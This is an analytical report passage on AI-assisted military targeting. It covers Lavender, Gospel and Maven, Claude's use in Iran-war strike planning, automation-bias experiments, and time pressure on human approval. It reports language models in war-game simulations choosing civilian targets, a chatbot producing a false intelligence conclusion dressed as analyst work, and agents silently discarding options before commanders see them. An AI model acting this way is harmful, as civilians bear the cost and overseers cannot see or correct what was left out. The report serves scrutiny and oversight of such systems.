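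According to the sources, the only required check on a suspected junior militant's identity was that he was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. B. said he listened for a male voice, spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping the approval. B. was describing his own work on junior suspects, though later accounts sometimes apply the 20 seconds to Israeli strikes in general. Another source said verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time.

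The check could catch some errors. If half of the 9,700 wrong flags in the invented example were women, it would remove 4,850 names and reduce the wrong share of the list from 26% to 15%. The real benefit was probably smaller, since software trained on male fighters would tend to pick out men. The check also could not protect a man whom the software had marked by mistake. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

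After the voice check, someone still had to consider the civilians in the house. Two sources said that in the first weeks the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, a fixed limit applied without weighing each case. According to a Spanish edition of the investigation, Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), software estimated how many people were at home by taking the number of residents registered before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents was counted as holding five people, even if all ten had stayed and taken in another family. To save time, nobody watched the house to check the estimate.

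Hours could pass between the software locating a suspect and the strike. One source recalled a man whom the software placed at home at eight in the evening. The air force bombed the building at three in the morning. By then he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were inside. In earlier wars, analysts had listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn who had died. The sources said the military dropped this step for junior suspects, so it had no routine way to check whether the 90% figure was still accurate.

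Commanders further up may have known even less about where a target had come from. Former Israeli officials cited by Ynet said that intelligence reports often did not show whether information came from a human source or from AI. A commander can't treat an AI inference with extra caution if the report doesn't identify it as one. One of the officials wasn't sure that even the people preparing the reports knew which it was.

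### What the Israeli military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it was a list of people whom forces may attack. In a longer statement (2024, updated 19 October 2026), the IDF said that an analyst must independently examine any suggestion from the software before an officer can approve the target. The military's procedures also require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm for each strike.

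The statement confirms that Gospel makes suggestions. It combines data from different sources and points analysts to objects that may have a military connection. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, describes the output as coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets, which go into a "target bank" if an analyst accepts them. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, summarises media reports that the output also includes a likely number of civilian casualties. If so, the person checking a building may also be relying on the software for the civilian-harm side of the proportionality assessment.

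Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the officers' account and the military's partly agree. In both, software gathers information and a person approves the target. The accounts differ mostly on what the person does before approving it. The military is largely describing its rules, and the officers are describing what they did, so both could be telling the truth if commanders relaxed the rules or their staff ignored them.

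Some of the claims can't be reconciled that way. If the military set a fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths for every junior suspect, it did not assess each strike individually. The military also denies that any AI system predicts who is a terrorist. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the unit's head of data science described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said officers set the threshold. The military could answer that he was describing a different tool, or one it no longer uses, and nobody outside the military can check.

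No independent body has confirmed the 20 seconds, the 90% or the 37,000. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully test such claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool that works as Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but could not document when or where the military used any of these systems. Sophia Goodfriend writes in the London Review of Books that her own sources confirm wide use of all three. That makes it more likely the systems mattered, but doesn't support any particular figure. Several of the most damaging details come from one or two of Abraham's six officers.

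David Omand, a former head of the British surveillance agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against jumping to conclusions. He said that people set the rules of engagement, so if things are going wrong, the fault is in the rules and not in malfunctioning machines. Much of the officers' account supports him. People chose the threshold, accepted a 10% error rate and decided that a male voice was enough. But the people who wrote those rules are not the ones whose approval appears beside each target, so an inquiry that looked only at the 20 seconds B. spent on a target would miss whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough.

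### Maven, from the yellow box to the weapon

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System shows its user more than Lavender reportedly did. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished documents from Palantir, the main contractor. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The software now combines many kinds of intelligence on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources.

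In the demonstrations, image-recognition software scans live drone or satellite footage and draws a yellow box around anything it classifies as a potential target. A user selects one of the boxes, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could attack it by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses from the list, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and the system can send a person's decision to fire directly to a weapon.

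Here too, people made choices before the yellow box appeared. They labelled at least 4 million training images of military objects such as warships, decided how confident the software must be before it draws a box, and compiled the no-strike list. A clinic missing from that list would get no blue box. But the user can compare the label with the picture. A trained analyst with a clear image may notice if the software has labelled a water tanker as a missile launcher. An analyst can't check a score for membership of an armed group in the same way from a man's face or voice. Even a clear picture of a warehouse may not show who is sleeping inside.

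Officials say that people make the decisions that matter. CSIS reports that human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the software's labels. Neither this report nor the Pentagon's assurance to Bloomberg about a human in the loop establishes how long the review takes or what the reviewer must look at. According to earlier Bloomberg reporting quoted in The Conversation, an operator using Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, an operator would spend an average of 45 seconds on each target instead of two minutes.

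CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but the evidence it gives is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison doesn't show how often either cell was wrong.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, makes a better case for the optimistic view. He said that before such software, his people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If the software does the collecting, analysts could spend far longer on each target, but that also depends on how many targets their commanders want. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

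### Adding language models

Palantir added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, through software it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024 it announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude has since powered Maven's language functions. Users can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants with access to particular tools and data, and, without writing code, build functions that run on a language model. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that handles US satellite imagery, said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. They can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections by the image-recognition software.

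By 2026 the US military was using Claude, inside Maven, to help select targets and plan strikes in the Iran war, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which cited the Guardian and the Washington Post. The Pentagon was by then in a dispute with Anthropic and had told its forces to stop using the company's models. In March a Marine Corps colonel confirmed that his service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part*). SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

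A language model's output is harder to check than a yellow box on an image. If the model writes that a convoy is "probably preparing an ambush", the analyst has no single image to compare with that sentence and would have to read the intercepts and reports behind it, even though the model was supposed to save that work.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) provides some evidence on how such models choose targets when nobody checks them. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute ran 90 simulated crises in three regions of the world. Three off-the-shelf models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, acted for nations in a conflict that developed over several turns. He measured how often they chose civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, which have both civilian and military functions. He also gave strikes a simulated casualty value, the number of non-combatants they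 would be expected to kill, and recorded the average and the maximum.

All three models attacked civilian objects, in breach of the principle of distinction, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, with a mean casualty value of 28.4. Gemini 2.5 chose an average of 0.90, with a mean casualty value of 17.6. Across the simulations, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so the models' strikes became more harmful to civilians as a crisis went on.

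The study tested public versions of models that have since been replaced, without the adaptation or human review that a military would probably add. It did not test Claude. Drinkall says that the study does not predict how military versions would behave, and that a crisis rarely has one right answer. The gap between the models is probably the more durable finding. An official who chose Llama over Gemini for this task would have received recommendations for almost four times as many civilian strikes. Choosing a supplier can therefore, like setting a threshold, change who is on the list before any approver sees it.

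### When software takes the initiative

The models in Drinkall's simulations acted as agents. An agent is software that receives a goal and works out its own steps towards it, whereas an ordinary chatbot waits for the next question. The prospect of using agents led to an argument in 2026 that initiative and interpretation, and with them most of the decision, might pass from people to software even if a human still approved every strike. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine anticipates the shift in initiative, and Villar's objection to finished target profiles is about interpretation.

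Concerns about initiative and interpretation also apply to some much simpler systems that predate AI agents. Lavender was a scoring program that needed no language model. By the officers' account, it put a man's name forward without anyone having to ask whether he was a militant, and its features already treated his phone habits as evidence of membership.

With agents, there are more choices and they are harder to find. A threshold is one number that an officer sets, and a force can test it by checking a sample of the names above it. Suppose a commander asks an agent to find the rocket launchers threatening a convoy. The agent might search some drone feeds and skip others, treat a week-old report as current, and discard two courses of action before presenting three. No person would have made each of these choices individually. Checking a sample of the approved targets wouldn't reveal the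 discarded options, one of which may have been to reroute the convoy.

Human staff have always filtered what a commander sees. Officers summarise, leave things out and present three options when there were five, and a tired captain keeps worse records than a computer. A well-designed agent could log every search and link every claim to its source, which would give the approver far more information than a score. But a commander can ask the captain why he dropped an option, and can discipline him for carelessness. A language model can also give a reason when asked, but the log of its searches would be better evidence, because the stated reason may not match how the model reached its recommendation.

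The public record doesn't show how far the shift has gone in practice. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, then only a scenario, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and develops one of its proposals, so a person still starts the inquiry. CSIS describes an example that Palantir published in March 2026, in which drone detections go to an agent that recommends possible next steps. Some of the initiative has moved to the software in that example. The Pentagon's Thunderforge programme goes further, at least in its design. Drinkall describes it as a planned system of agents that would draft operations plans and orders and test courses of action in automated war games, with human oversight built in.

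None of these examples shows an agent deciding whom to attack in a real operation. The reports from the Iran war establish that Claude had a part in target selection, but not whether an analyst or the software first suggested a given target. The argument is therefore much stronger as an account of where the Pentagon and its suppliers are heading than of how American strikes happened in 2026. To test it, an investigator would need to know who opened each inquiry, what the software left out, and how often the person approving the target changed or refused the software's proposal.

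## How well people check a machine's recommendations

A person who has to approve a machine's nominations can trust the machine too much or too little. Excessive trust, known as automation bias, leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice in favour of one's own less accurate judgment.

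Distrusting a machine can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Telling officers to distrust their software would therefore not be enough, because they have to accept its good target nominations as well as reject its bad ones. Several experiments give some idea of how well people do both.

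### Experiments with aircraft, drones and dilemmas

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simple military task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants decided from a few visible features whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only 10 or 7 seconds to look. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either well tested or still in testing, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

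People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

The study measured whether participants switched their answers, though, which counts corrected mistakes as well as new ones. Participants had got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to take advice, so it is hard to tell how much of the switching was due to bias.

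Kahn and her colleagues addressed this problem by repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, looking at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the civilians in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). They also report figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

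When cadets did not switch to the AI's wrong answer, they had not always caught the error. Some would already have made the same mistake and kept their answer when the AI agreed. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians identified 52%. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, cadets ended up right in roughly 69% of the rounds with wrong advice, and civilians in roughly 34%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and hid nothing.

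Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, when there was nothing to reject. Taken literally, it would mean that people rejected nearly all correct advice, because the advice was correct in only about half the rounds.

People were much easier to sway in a simulation of drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in succession, for 650 milliseconds each. Each image had a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. The participants, who had been reminded that a mistake could kill children,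 then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and the 423 in the second reversed 67.3%. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Most first answers were right, so a random objection was more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants still reversed 65.1% of the identifications disputed by a plain machine that displayed its responses in a text box.

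Much of the gap between the two sets of results probably comes from what people could check. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas the drone participants could not see the symbol again and had to weigh the robot's answer against their memory of it. Drone participants who changed their answer had rated their confidence in it at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs.

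Advice can also shift a judgment that has no agreed right answer. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 62 US military cadets who spent three months in command exercises with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then used a five-point scale to choose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, and 48% of the cadets changed their answer. The share was almost the same for robot and human advisers, even though some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. When the adviser then urged them to protect civilians instead, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

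The study had only 21 cadets in the human group, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the advisers. It also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice. But it suggests that a recommendation can influence how people weigh civilian deaths against a military gain, which is the part of the proportionality rule that software cannot calculate.

### How far these tasks resemble targeting

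Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. An officer planning a strike on a building may have hours to decide, several kinds of intelligence and a lawyer to consult, and she has been trained for the job. For these reasons, the experiments probably make people look worse at checking a machine's recommendations than they are.

Other differences suggest that officers may check recommendations less carefully than the participants did. The advice in these experiments was wrong about half the time, and a military would be unlikely to field a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with help that was always highly accurate than with help whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen the software get nine nominations right has less reason to check the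 tenth closely. The Israeli officers also said they had superiors demanding more targets and orders to treat the output as a command, and no participant had either. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm too much, its leaders are at fault, not the operator's psychology.

The aircraft experiments also did not test whether people notice what a machine leaves out, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. This gap is serious because if the software's estimate leaves out a family who moved into a house last week, no flag appears to accept or reject.

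### What the catch rate depends on

In the invented example of a scored list, the software flagged 9,700 people who were not fighters. If reviewers catch a share c of them, 9,700 × (1 − c) remain on the list. The table assumes the reviewers keep all 27,000 fighters on it.

| Wrong flags caught (c) | Non-fighters left on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,700 | 26% |
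| 20% | 7,760 | 22% |
| 50% | 4,850 | 15% |
| 80% | 1,940 | 7% |

Reviewers could remove 80% of the wrong names without any skill, by striking off four names in five at random. That would leave 1,940 non-fighters and only 5,400 fighters, so 26% of the list would still be wrong. To lower that share, reviewers have to reject wrong names at a higher rate than right ones, so they need information they can use to tell the two apart.

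To check a man the machine has listed as a target, a reviewer needs evidence that could contradict the machine, such as a recent photograph, a source who knows the family or footage of what the man is doing. The machine's score can't provide this, because everyone on the list has a high score. The phone records behind the score may not help either. If a son is carrying his father's phone, the records will look just as suspicious on a second reading.

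In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) describe a successful check in which software flags someone as a threat, but a human reviewing the video sees that the person is unarmed. The reviewer can interpret the video without the software's help, even if the software analysed the same video. Wood and Rebera argue more broadly that good character, practical judgment and trained intuition can make up for much of what users don't know about how a system works. But in their example, the footage matters at least as much as the reviewer's character.

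Adding reviewers helps only if they don't all miss the same errors. If two people independently catch half of 9,700 wrong flags each, 2,425 remain. If the second person reads the same summary as the first and misses the same errors, 4,850 remain, even though two people have approved each name.

Trained people can miss a machine's mistakes even when they have the original evidence in front of them. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Readers may have noticed somewhat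 more of the wrong suggestions than these figures indicate, because they could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category.

The catch rate, c, is therefore the share of the machine's mistakes that the evidence would expose, multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer notices and acts on. If footage would expose half of the wrong flags and reviewers act on 40% of those, c is 20%, and 7,760 non-fighters stay on the list. More careful reviewers could raise c to 50% at most, because the footage would not expose the other half of the wrong flags.

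Tests on easy cases may also overestimate how often people catch a machine's errors. In the ship-collision experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the researchers made the automation err more often as the encounters became harder, because they thought this pattern highly plausible in real systems. If they are right, machines err most often in hard cases, when people are least able to notice.

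The order of a list can affect where reviewers look. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an earlier study in which researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint database search before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print the shuffling had made look like the best match. An officer reviewing a target list sorted by score might likewise spend most of his time on the highest scores, where there are probably the fewest mistakes.

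Reviewers may also become less independent over time. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and extended them to ambiguous cases. After months with one system, a reviewer may have learned to be suspicious of the same things the software flags.

### The Chinese ship

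In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with AI. CNN first reported this on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public information and classified signals intelligence, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials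 examined the report more closely and found the error. The operation did not go ahead.

A human check therefore stopped the interception, but only at the last moment, and it isn't clear what prompted the check. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* emphasizes officials' discovery that AI had generated the report. If that discovery made them doubt the claim, an AI label on the first page might have raised the same doubt before anyone took off. Instead, the standard format made the chatbot's conclusion look like the work of a trained analyst. Former Israeli officials described a similar problem with reports that did not show which information came from AI. Intelligence experts also complained that the United States has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

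The account relies on anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command, which supplied the original intelligence, responded to CNN's requests for comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The plan was to board the ship, not to sink it. The case became public because someone caught the error, and a false report that nobody questioned would be much less likely to reach the press.

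People may find a machine's mistakes harder to resist when a chatbot presents them in fluent prose than when they appear as a bare score. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as plausible but found no study that tested it directly. There is some evidence that language models can mislead experts. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

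### Explanations, scores, training and warnings

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining how a machine works keeps people from trusting it too much. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* draws on earlier studies by the same Australian researchers, in which showing people more about the automation improved how accurately they used it by 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. But a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

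Targeting software could easily produce explanations of this kind. Suppose the screen shows that a man's score is high because he has moved house twice and changed his phone three times. These facts explain only why the score is high, though they sound like evidence against him. The review found that the most effective designs pushed people to verify the output for themselves.

A confidence score is the software's estimate of how likely it is to be right, and it helps a reviewer only if it is accurate. The aircraft experiments showed no scores, but they varied how well tested the adviser was said to be. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as better tested raised switching towards its advice by 1.7 percentage points. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested, human or AI, as for one described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues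 interpret this as well-calibrated trust, which would be sensible in ordinary life. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it made wrong advice more persuasive too. A high confidence score could also make wrong advice more persuasive if nobody has checked how often targets with that score turn out to be genuine.

Training has better support, though the evidence doesn't come from a randomized trial. The cadets, who study AI and military decision-making, resisted wrong advice better than the civilians did. But they attend a selective American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries and took part three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference. Among the radiologists, experience more than doubled the share of correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong,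 but even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background switched most often, so a short course might even backfire if individuals follow the same curve as they learn. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether they do.

Warnings seem too weak to stop most people from deferring to a machine. In the drone experiments, the robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but most of them still deferred to it when it disagreed. The warning may have helped somewhat, but the experiments couldn't measure this because every group received it.

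Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in Holbrook and colleagues' own study had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and this did not prevent overtrust. Deciding first is probably more useful when the reviewer has reliable information on which to base the decision.

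### Compared with whom?

Unaided people also misidentify targets, so supporters of decision support are right that a flawless reviewer is the wrong standard. A military deciding whether to use such a system should compare how well the human alone, the machine alone and the two together identify targets.

People working with a machine do not always do better than either would alone. On the Vincennes, according to Kahn and colleagues, the machine alone would have been right. In the first drone experiment, people were less accurate with a robot that disagreed with them than they had been alone, although this was a severe test because the robot was guessing. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* is a more realistic study of undersea threat detection, in which software pointed out possible targets. Alert operators did no better with the software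 than without it. Tiredness did not reduce their detection rate when they had the software's help, but it made them more confident in their false alarms.

Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli military appears to have published a comparison of analysts alone, software alone and the two together for the systems it has used in war. Even a comparison that favoured the combination would leave out the number of targets. Suppose that analysts without software would be wrong about 30% of the people they nominate, but would have time to nominate only 2,000. They would put 600 non-fighters on the list. The software alone is wrong about 26% of its list, and reviewers who catch 80% of its mistakes reduce the error rate to 7%. The combination is by far the most accurate of the three, but it still leaves 1,940 non-fighters on the list, more than three times as many as the unaided analysts. A commander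 could answer that it also identifies 27,000 fighters instead of 1,400. Whether that justifies the extra danger to civilians depends on how many people the force needs to attack, which the error rate does not measure.

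## What time pressure does to human approval

An analyst who has only forty seconds to review a target nominated by a machine may only have time to read the machine's score, while an hour would let her look for evidence that contradicts the nomination. How long she gets depends partly on the target and partly on her superiors' decisions about staffing and pace.

A force planning to bomb a building has hours or days to decide, because the building doesn't move. A launcher on a truck may drive off within minutes, and a missile may arrive in well under two minutes. Once an enemy jams a drone's radio link, nobody can give the drone further instructions.

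| Situation | Time to decide | What a person can still judge | Do more staff help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike | Hours to days, often after months on a list | What the target is, who is nearby, whether the harm would be excessive | Yes, a great deal |
| Fleeting target | Minutes | Whether this is the right object, and whether civilians are visibly close | Somewhat |
| Incoming missile | Seconds | Whether to fire or hold fire, if the display gives a reason for doubt | Hardly at all |
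| Drone with a jammed link | None once contact is lost | Nothing after that point | Only before launch |

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to War on the Rocks, that pace leaves roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure would apply only if one person reviewed every target in sequence, without sleep, and started when the war did.

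Reviewers can work at the same time. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 person-hours, or about 21 people working one eight-hour shift. Two hours on each would take 2,000 person-hours, or 250 people. If an analyst, a lawyer and an officer each spent ten minutes on every target, the force would need about 63 people. These numbers aren't impossible, since the United States moved thousands of service members to the region in the month before the war, but trained analysts and military lawyers are harder to find than troops in general.

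Commanders with the authority to approve a strike are even scarcer. If one general insisted on approving all 1,000 targets himself, extra analysts would improve the files he received but would not give him more time to read them. He would have to delegate some approvals or start earlier.

Much of the work started before the attack. Park writes in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, a CSIS analysis, that American forces spent the first day working from a long-standing target list kept by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East. In an official account, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, Lopez (2026) quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets. Caine also said that the opening salvos hit "hundreds of preplanned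 targets". Hvylya reports that Israeli planners brought a bank of thousands of Iranian targets to the preparations.

None of these accounts establishes how many of the 1,000 targets were ready when the war began. If all of them were, four or five people could have given each target two hours' review over the previous three months. If only 700 were ready, reviewing the other 300 for two hours each would have taken 75 people on the day itself. The 86-second figure therefore doesn't show that anyone approved a target that quickly.

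However, a target that analysts prepared years ago needs to be checked again before the attack. One of the strikes on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 168 children and 14 adults, according to Iranian state media. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 in which the school and a Revolutionary Guard base shared one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. An analyst had raised concerns about the target as early as 2019, according to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026), but the military kept revalidating it.

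The target database contained warnings that information about possible targets was badly out of date. Anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). American doctrine includes a procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, called vetting, but it is optional. The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether CENTCOM had used it before the attack.

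If these accounts are right, the Minab target had been in the database for more than ten years, and the rush came only at the end. The attackers had some military reasons for not waiting. Hitting radars and missile launchers at the same time protects aircrews, and Caine said a "trigger event" determined the timing of the first strikes. But surprise doesn't seem a good reason to include a building whose file carried a warning. Commanders could have left such buildings until the second week and had someone look at a new picture first.

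The later days may have put more pressure on reviewers than the first. Park reports that the Americans settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day. Park suggests that as the original list ran out, the supply of new targets slowed because each had to be identified, validated and developed into an attack plan. Reviewing each target for two hours would take 75 to 125 people a day, and these targets, unlike those on the original list, had not had months of preparation.

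Even the slower pace was high by recent standards. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) conservatively estimates that the United States and Israel hit about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours. The American-led coalition against the Islamic State took six months to hit just over 3,000. Israel averaged about 478 a day in the first weeks of its war in Gaza. Airwars warns that such comparisons are imperfect, because militaries may report targets, strikes or munitions, and one target may take several strikes.

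Software makes this pace possible, but commanders choose how to use the time it saves. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said that AI helps his planners do hours or days of work in seconds (Defense One, 2026). In a briefing quoted by the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he presented this as a way to act "faster than the enemy can react". A commander could also use the saved hours to check each target for longer.

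In US Army exercises, about 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000. With 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, a cell of 2,000 has 16 person-hours per target, while a cell of 20 has less than ten minutes of one person's time. Not everyone in the larger cell would have been reviewing targets, and software may do some of their work better than they did. But a force that uses AI mainly to reduce its staff is also choosing to have fewer people available to notice a mistake.

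Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that judgment becomes a procedure when militaries associate success with the speed and scale of targeting. She wants reviewers to have the time, training and authority to question what the software produces. But as War on the Rocks points out, examining a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. For planned strikes, a force can usually make time for this review by adding reviewers or striking fewer targets each day.

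### Targets that may leave

Waiting has a more obvious military disadvantage when the target is fleeting. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical case in which a senior enemy commander is in a compound in a crowded district, close to an important cultural site. He is in contact with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire. A strike would be lawful but would almost certainly end the talks. The commander then prepares to leave for an unknown destination.

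His opponents could have settled some of this earlier by having a lawyer assess a strike on the compound, a diplomat explain what the talks were worth, and planners choose a weapon that would spare the cultural site. In the last few minutes, the person approving the strike can check that the man on the screen is the right one and that no bus has stopped outside, but she cannot find out who else has been sleeping in the compound that week unless someone has been watching it.

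Adding staff helps up to a point, because one person can watch the video while another consults the no-strike list and a third calls the lawyer. But extra staff can't make evidence appear sooner. If it takes three days of observation to learn who uses a building, adding analysts won't make it possible in ten minutes.

Several sources that agree can mislead a person in a hurry. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

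Ramos thinks software that could compare the sensor feeds and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or aiming a rifle. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. But in two of the best-known cases of mistaken fire by air-defence crews, the victims were flying in airspace with published routes and procedures.

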